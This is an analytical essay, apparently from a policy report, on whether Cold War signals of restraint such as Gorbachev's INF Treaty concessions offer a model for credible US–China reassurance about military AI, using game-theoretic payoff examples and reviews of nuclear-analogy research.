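A promise not to launch AI-aided first strikes rates highest on cost and asymmetry because it gives up the option a greedy state would most want and its rival most fears. But those ratings mean little until the rival has something to check. Withdrawing the missiles needed for such an attack would raise the ratings for irreversibility and verifiability to partial.

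AI-designed weapons are rated partial on irreversibility because a state that had held back would need time to test and build them, even if AI produced the designs quickly. The consistency ratings reflect existing policy. American rules already call for human judgement over the use of force, and China's armed forces say commanders stay in charge. Neither country has comparable limits on first strikes or AI-designed weapons. A binding war powers law in the United States would also be a real change.

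### Reasons to hold back from renunciation

New rules may make a rival think a weapon is close, and this risk applies especially to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Patell and Guest warn that revising it could suggest that officials had learned of a new capability. The Pentagon could make such changes early and on a regular schedule, so that the timing reveals little. Congress's defence legislation for 2026 provided for a Pentagon committee on the future of AI, whose duties include guardrails against misuse. The committee's routine work might attract less suspicion than an emergency announcement. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AI can do in war, though companies looking for investors have more influence over that than the US government does.

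There is also a good case for keeping much military AI. It can help analysts search satellite images, find software flaws before an attacker does and work out who was behind a cyberattack. A country that gave up these uses while its rival secretly kept them would be easier to attack, so even a security-seeking state would hesitate to give them up. Mueller notes that some protective measures, such as better ways to identify attackers, give a rival little reason to feel threatened. A narrow promise about surprise attack would therefore be easier to keep than a general ban, and a frightened government would have to give up less.

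Even a purely defensive use of AI can alarm a rival. An AI system that could shoot down most incoming missiles would raise the same fear of a first strike that SDI did.

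## Where the comparison between Soviet arms and AI breaks down

Missile defence frightened Moscow in the 1980s and could frighten Beijing today, but a few parallels of this kind do not make the two cases alike. Written out in steps, the argument from the Soviet record to AI runs as follows:

1. Cost, irreversibility, asymmetry, verifiability and consistency with domestic change made some Soviet signals credible.
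2. Signals of AI restraint can have the same features.
3. Features that made a signal credible in the 1980s would do so again.
4. So signals of AI restraint can be credible.

The second premise is partly true. A compute cap with inspectors can have most of the features to some degree, while a bare promise about military AI has few. The third premise usually goes unstated, and it is the easiest to doubt.

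Six differences between Soviet arms and AI complicate the argument. Two of them weaken it, because AI might one day give a state far more power than it has now, and nobody can destroy knowledge as Soviet crews destroyed missiles. The other four mostly mean that a state would have to send different signals. The state sending them would be strong, companies hold much of the technology, AI has great civilian value, and leaders change.

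### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same objections to the analogy come up repeatedly: AI is mostly software, it changes quickly, private companies build it, and inspectors would struggle to see what it is doing.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison outright. A nuclear programme needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. AI's closest equivalent is chips, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced ones into China. Horowitz and Kahn would rather governments build on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects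 to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, because doing so encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that helped make the arms race so dangerous.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly argue against copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and the controls on nuclear materials that surround it. Reassurance depends less on the physics of weapons than those controls do. Kydd's game contains no weapons, only what each state gains or loses and what it sees the other do. A difference between missiles and AI therefore matters for reassurance when it changes those gains and losses or what the rival can observe.

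Hatz defends nuclear comparisons on similar grounds. Researchers can borrow a concept such as deterrence, or learn from a plan that failed, even if the two technologies have little in common. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, also defends limited use of them. McNamara accepts that a poor parallel can lead to futile policy, but thinks that GRIT, Osgood's series of small conciliatory steps, could help the great powers manage the risks of AI.

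### Power that a state does not have yet

An American official in 1987 could count Soviet missiles and estimate what they would do in a war. A Chinese official judging American restraint in AI would also have to consider weapons that nobody has invented. This is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, in which a state may behave well while others can punish it and then change its behaviour once they can't.

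In their model, a rival may attack to stop the leading state from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Both security-seeking and greedy leading states want to avoid that war. Suppose avoiding it is worth 10 to either type, and exploiting the rival later is worth a further 100 to the greedy type. The rival will attack unless it sees a convincing signal.

| What the leading state accepts | Payoff to a security-seeking state | Payoff to a greedy state |
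|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the rival attacks | 0 | 0 |
| A sunk cost of 5 | 5 | 105, after exploiting its rival |
| A sunk cost of 50 | −40, so it refuses | 60, after exploiting its rival |
| A penalty of 60 for exploiting | 10 | 50, after exploiting and paying |
| A penalty of 120 for exploiting | 10 | 10, because exploiting would leave it with −10 |

The security-seeking state would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war, while the greedy state would accept up to 110 because it would also gain a chance to dominate. The greedy state can therefore match any sunk cost that the security-seeking state would accept. A sacrifice of 50 would show that the state is greedy, since only the greedy state would make it. Spreading the cost over later years doesn't help if the state must bear it whatever it does.

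Kydd's result was more hopeful because winning trust was worth the same to both types of state, and the greedy type lost more by making the opening move. In the AI case, the sunk cost is the same for both types, and the greedy state has far more to gain from being trusted.

A penalty for exploiting the rival works better. If the penalty is above 100, even a greedy state does best by leaving its rival alone. Both types would accept such a penalty, so the rival still can't tell which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know. Accepting a penalty reveals the sender's type only if a greedy state would rather go to war immediately than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up. Such a state would refuse a penalty above 110, and its refusal would show that it is greedy.

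It is hard to see who could impose a penalty that large on a state strong enough to dominate everyone else. Patell and Guest consider having the state deposit assets with a third country, which would keep them if the state attacked. Each version has problems:

- If the state gets its assets back on a fixed date, a greedy government can wait until the day after.
- The deposit may look trivial once AI has made the country rich. The state could add to it as its economy grows, or deposit things that AI cannot make more of, such as historical artefacts. Few governments would give up world domination to save their museums, though.
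- The state could try to take the deposit back by force. The holder could respond by destroying it as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike two targets at once.

The INF Treaty worked differently, because destroying the SS-20s removed some of what a greedy Soviet leader could have gained later. An AI signal could also reduce the later gain, which is the 100 in the example, if the leading state withdrew the missiles it would need for a disarming strike. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that rules out exploitation altogether, and they consider it more speculative. The prospect of future power therefore badly weakens the analogy for signals that depend on sacrifice alone, but weakens it much less for signals that remove the means of attack.

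### Aims that change when power arrives

A security-seeking government may not stay that way, which is the problem of type shift. Let *c* be what a war now would cost the rival, and *V* what the rival would lose if the leading state later dominated it. Let *p* be the chance that a government with no wish to dominate will have become greedy by the time it can. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds back from war only if

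*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance of a change that leads to domination. If it would lose 1,000 from domination, the limit falls to 1 per cent. A change of aims can also make a penalty too weak. A penalty of 120 restrains a government that values domination at 100, but not a successor that values it at 500.

These limits apply when the rival is certain that the leading state will gain the power to dominate. Patell and Guest expect real governments to be much less sure, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose Chinese officials see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would reach it first. They then see a 30 per cent chance of facing a dominant United States. If they can tolerate a 10 per cent overall risk of being exploited,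 they can accept a one-in-three chance that a dominant United States would exploit them. Washington would find it much easier to get their suspicion below one in three than below one in ten.

It would help further if Beijing expected any American advantage to be temporary. Restraint would then have to last only until China caught up.

Sunk costs remain uninformative even when a government doubts that it will become dominant. If a greedy American government sees a 30 per cent chance of becoming dominant, avoiding war is worth 40 to it (10 plus 30 per cent of 100). Avoiding war is still worth only 10 to a security-seeking government, so the greedy one would accept a larger sunk cost.

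There are good reasons to doubt that AI will let one country dominate. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points out that a nuclear-armed country can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects such weapons to protect a country even from a rival that AI has made vastly richer. If the rival also built a near-perfect missile defence, the threatened country could try to smuggle small nuclear devices across the border. Horowitz and Kahn add that AI's strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. They say superintelligence might be an exception but call it an unproven concept.

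Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the same volume, sees uncertainty as the main danger and expects states to misjudge each other during a long, ambiguous period before the most powerful AI arrives. This is compatible with Patell and Guest's argument, because the effect of uncertainty depends on what governments are unsure about. Beijing has less reason to attack if it doubts that anyone can dominate, but more reason if it believes that someone can and does not know how close the Americans are. A single breakthrough could quickly remove the doubt that anyone can dominate, and reassurance that had depended on that doubt would then be too weak.

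### A sender that acts from strength

Gorbachev was reassuring Washington while Soviet power was declining. The decline made his motives harder to read, since a greedy state short of money might have made similar arms cuts, but it also made the Soviet Union safer to trust. Yoder explains that other countries worry less about a declining state's future intentions because they become less exposed to it over time. They have also usually seen how it behaved at the peak of its power, when it was freest to do as it liked.

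A rising state has good reasons to cooperate while it is still weak, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. Washington could learn little about China's aims from its cooperation with American-led institutions, because a hostile China would also have avoided confrontation while its economy grew.

The leader in AI would probably be strong already and still gaining power. Unlike Gorbachev's, its restraint couldn't be explained by poverty, so it would be better evidence of what the leader wanted at the time. But its rival would become more exposed every year, and would need more evidence of what the leader would want later.

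Restraint would reveal the most once the leading state had a real advantage and little to fear from using it. If the United States gained a lead in some AI-based weapon and made no new demands on China, Beijing would learn more from that than from a promise made before the lead existed, although a patient greedy state might still be waiting for a bigger lead.

An offer from the stronger side can also look like a trap. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also reviews, give a wider set of reasons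 for its failure, including growing Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and concerns about sovereignty.

If the leader in AI proposed a freeze, its rival would suspect it of trying to preserve its lead. The leader would do better to let its rival catch up part of the way, or to give up something that it alone had. The leader therefore has to take even more care than Gorbachev did to give up more than its rival does, but its restraint can still be credible.

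### Companies that hold the technology

Governments developed nuclear weapons and kept control of them. But as McNamara notes, private companies drive progress in AI, and the American military now relies heavily on civilian technology. Gorbachev could order his army to withdraw tanks, but an American president who wanted a company to stop training a model would need legal authority or the company's agreement. The company could also lobby against the restriction or challenge it in court.

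Patell and Guest reply that the government, probably through its armed forces, would carry out the acts a rival fears most. It can buy what it needs from companies, so rules on its own conduct still matter. This is a good answer to the worry that a signal from Washington would come from the wrong actor, but it is weaker if a company could hand the government a decisive capability within days. Beijing would then want limits on what the company could build as well as on what the army could do with it.

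Private ownership makes some signals hard to arrange. A government might want to leave its AI facilities open to attack as a pledge of good behaviour. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that this would be politically difficult in the United States because several private firms own most of the industry.

The contrast with the Soviet Union is not absolute, since the Soviet army carried out the promise about river-crossing units only loosely. American law may even have an advantage over a leader's orders, because if Congress bound both the companies and the armed forces, despite heavy lobbying, a later president could not easily reverse the decision alone. Such a law would take longer to arrange than Gorbachev's troop cuts, but China might reasonably expect it to outlast a presidential promise. Company ownership therefore changes who has to be bound but doesn't stop a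 signal from working.

### Knowledge that nobody can destroy

Once Soviet crews had destroyed the SS-20s, the force was gone. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can delete in front of inspectors while keeping a copy elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn stress that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, and that companies often have commercial reasons to spread their models.

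After the INF Treaty, Soviet engineers still knew how to build an SS-20, but they would probably have needed years to replace the force. AI restraint can also focus on things that take time to replace. Several researchers reviewed by Hatz favour controlling advanced chips for this reason, much as governments control uranium.

Chips are a weaker substitute than this comparison suggests. Inspectors cannot detect them by radiation, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can use it without repeating the training run. A limit on chips also weakens every year, unlike the destruction of a missile. Copyable knowledge therefore weakens the analogy. A state can make its AI restraint slow to reverse, but rebuilding a missile force after the INF Treaty would probably have taken longer.

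The ease of copying is reassuring in one respect, because it also makes knowledge hard to keep secret. Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Hatz summarises, describes how Soviet spies got past the security around the first atomic bomb. Ord expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate even under very strict security, leaving rival teams close behind. If so, a country would struggle to build a long secret lead, and its rivals would have less reason to fear domination.

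### The price of giving up civilian benefits

SS-20 missiles had no civilian use, and scrapping them saved the cost of maintaining them. A broad limit on AI could slow medical research and economic growth, so even an honest state would give up a lot by accepting one.

Losing growth would not make the limit more convincing, because the loss hurts security-seeking and greedy states alike. In the earlier example, avoiding war was worth 10. If a broad limit reduced each state's payoff by 15, the security-seeking state would refuse it and accept the risk of war. The greedy state would still agree if it expected to exploit its rival later.

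A rival learns more from a limit that would mainly hamper a greedy state. Withdrawing the missiles needed for a disarming strike would not slow drug trials, but a broad limit on AI could. If only a broad limit will do, states can reduce what they lose by sharing the benefits of the AI they still allow. Hatz describes one such plan, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Its members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The plan would reassure China only if China were a member, since otherwise it would look like another export control.

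Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* disputes the idea that a clear line separated these from dangerous uses from the start. Most proliferation crises were disputes over where that line was. States negotiated it over time and adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof.

AI's mixed uses need not rule out agreement, and they don't make reassurance impossible. But the line between civilian and military uses will be harder to draw for AI than it was for Soviet arms, because the same model can serve a hospital and an army. AI's civilian value is therefore a reason to prefer narrow signals of restraint to broad ones.

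### New leaders and the end of the INF Treaty

Even the INF Treaty, the most successful of the Soviet-era arms agreements considered here, did not last. The United States withdrew in August 2019, 27 years after the Soviet Union dissolved. McNamara lists the withdrawal among several recent breakdowns in arms control. American officials accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and complained that the treaty left China free to build missiles of the same range.

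The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty does not mean that Gorbachev's signal failed. The treaty had been in force for 31 years, including the period when Americans had to decide whether to trust him, and nobody could reassemble the destroyed missiles. But 16 days after leaving, the United States flight-tested a ground-launched cruise missile adapted from a naval one. Although one test is far from a deployed force, a state with closely related weapons can start again faster than the destruction of its old missiles would suggest.

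A change of leadership could also have undone Soviet promises, but a broken promise could do much more harm with AI. If a new Soviet government had left the treaty early, NATO would have had time to respond. But China might never get another chance to respond if an American government abandoned restraint after gaining a decisive advantage.

Small risks also add up. Suppose each new American leadership has a 5 per cent chance of abandoning restraint. After two changes of leadership the total risk is almost 10 per cent, the most the rival would accept in the earlier example. After five changes it is about 23 per cent.

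Yoder quotes Fearon's argument that promises which tie a leader's hands work less well over long periods, because leaders and circumstances change. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and holding regular talks so that each government renews its assurances. Both could help, but neither binds the next president, and an official with a good record might behave differently once their country was dominant.

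A state that expects its leaders to change should prefer steps that would take a successor a long time to undo, and it should repeat its signals under each new government. These commitments need to last as long as the danger does. If rivals could catch up with the state leading in AI in two or three years, perhaps only one or two governments would have to keep them.
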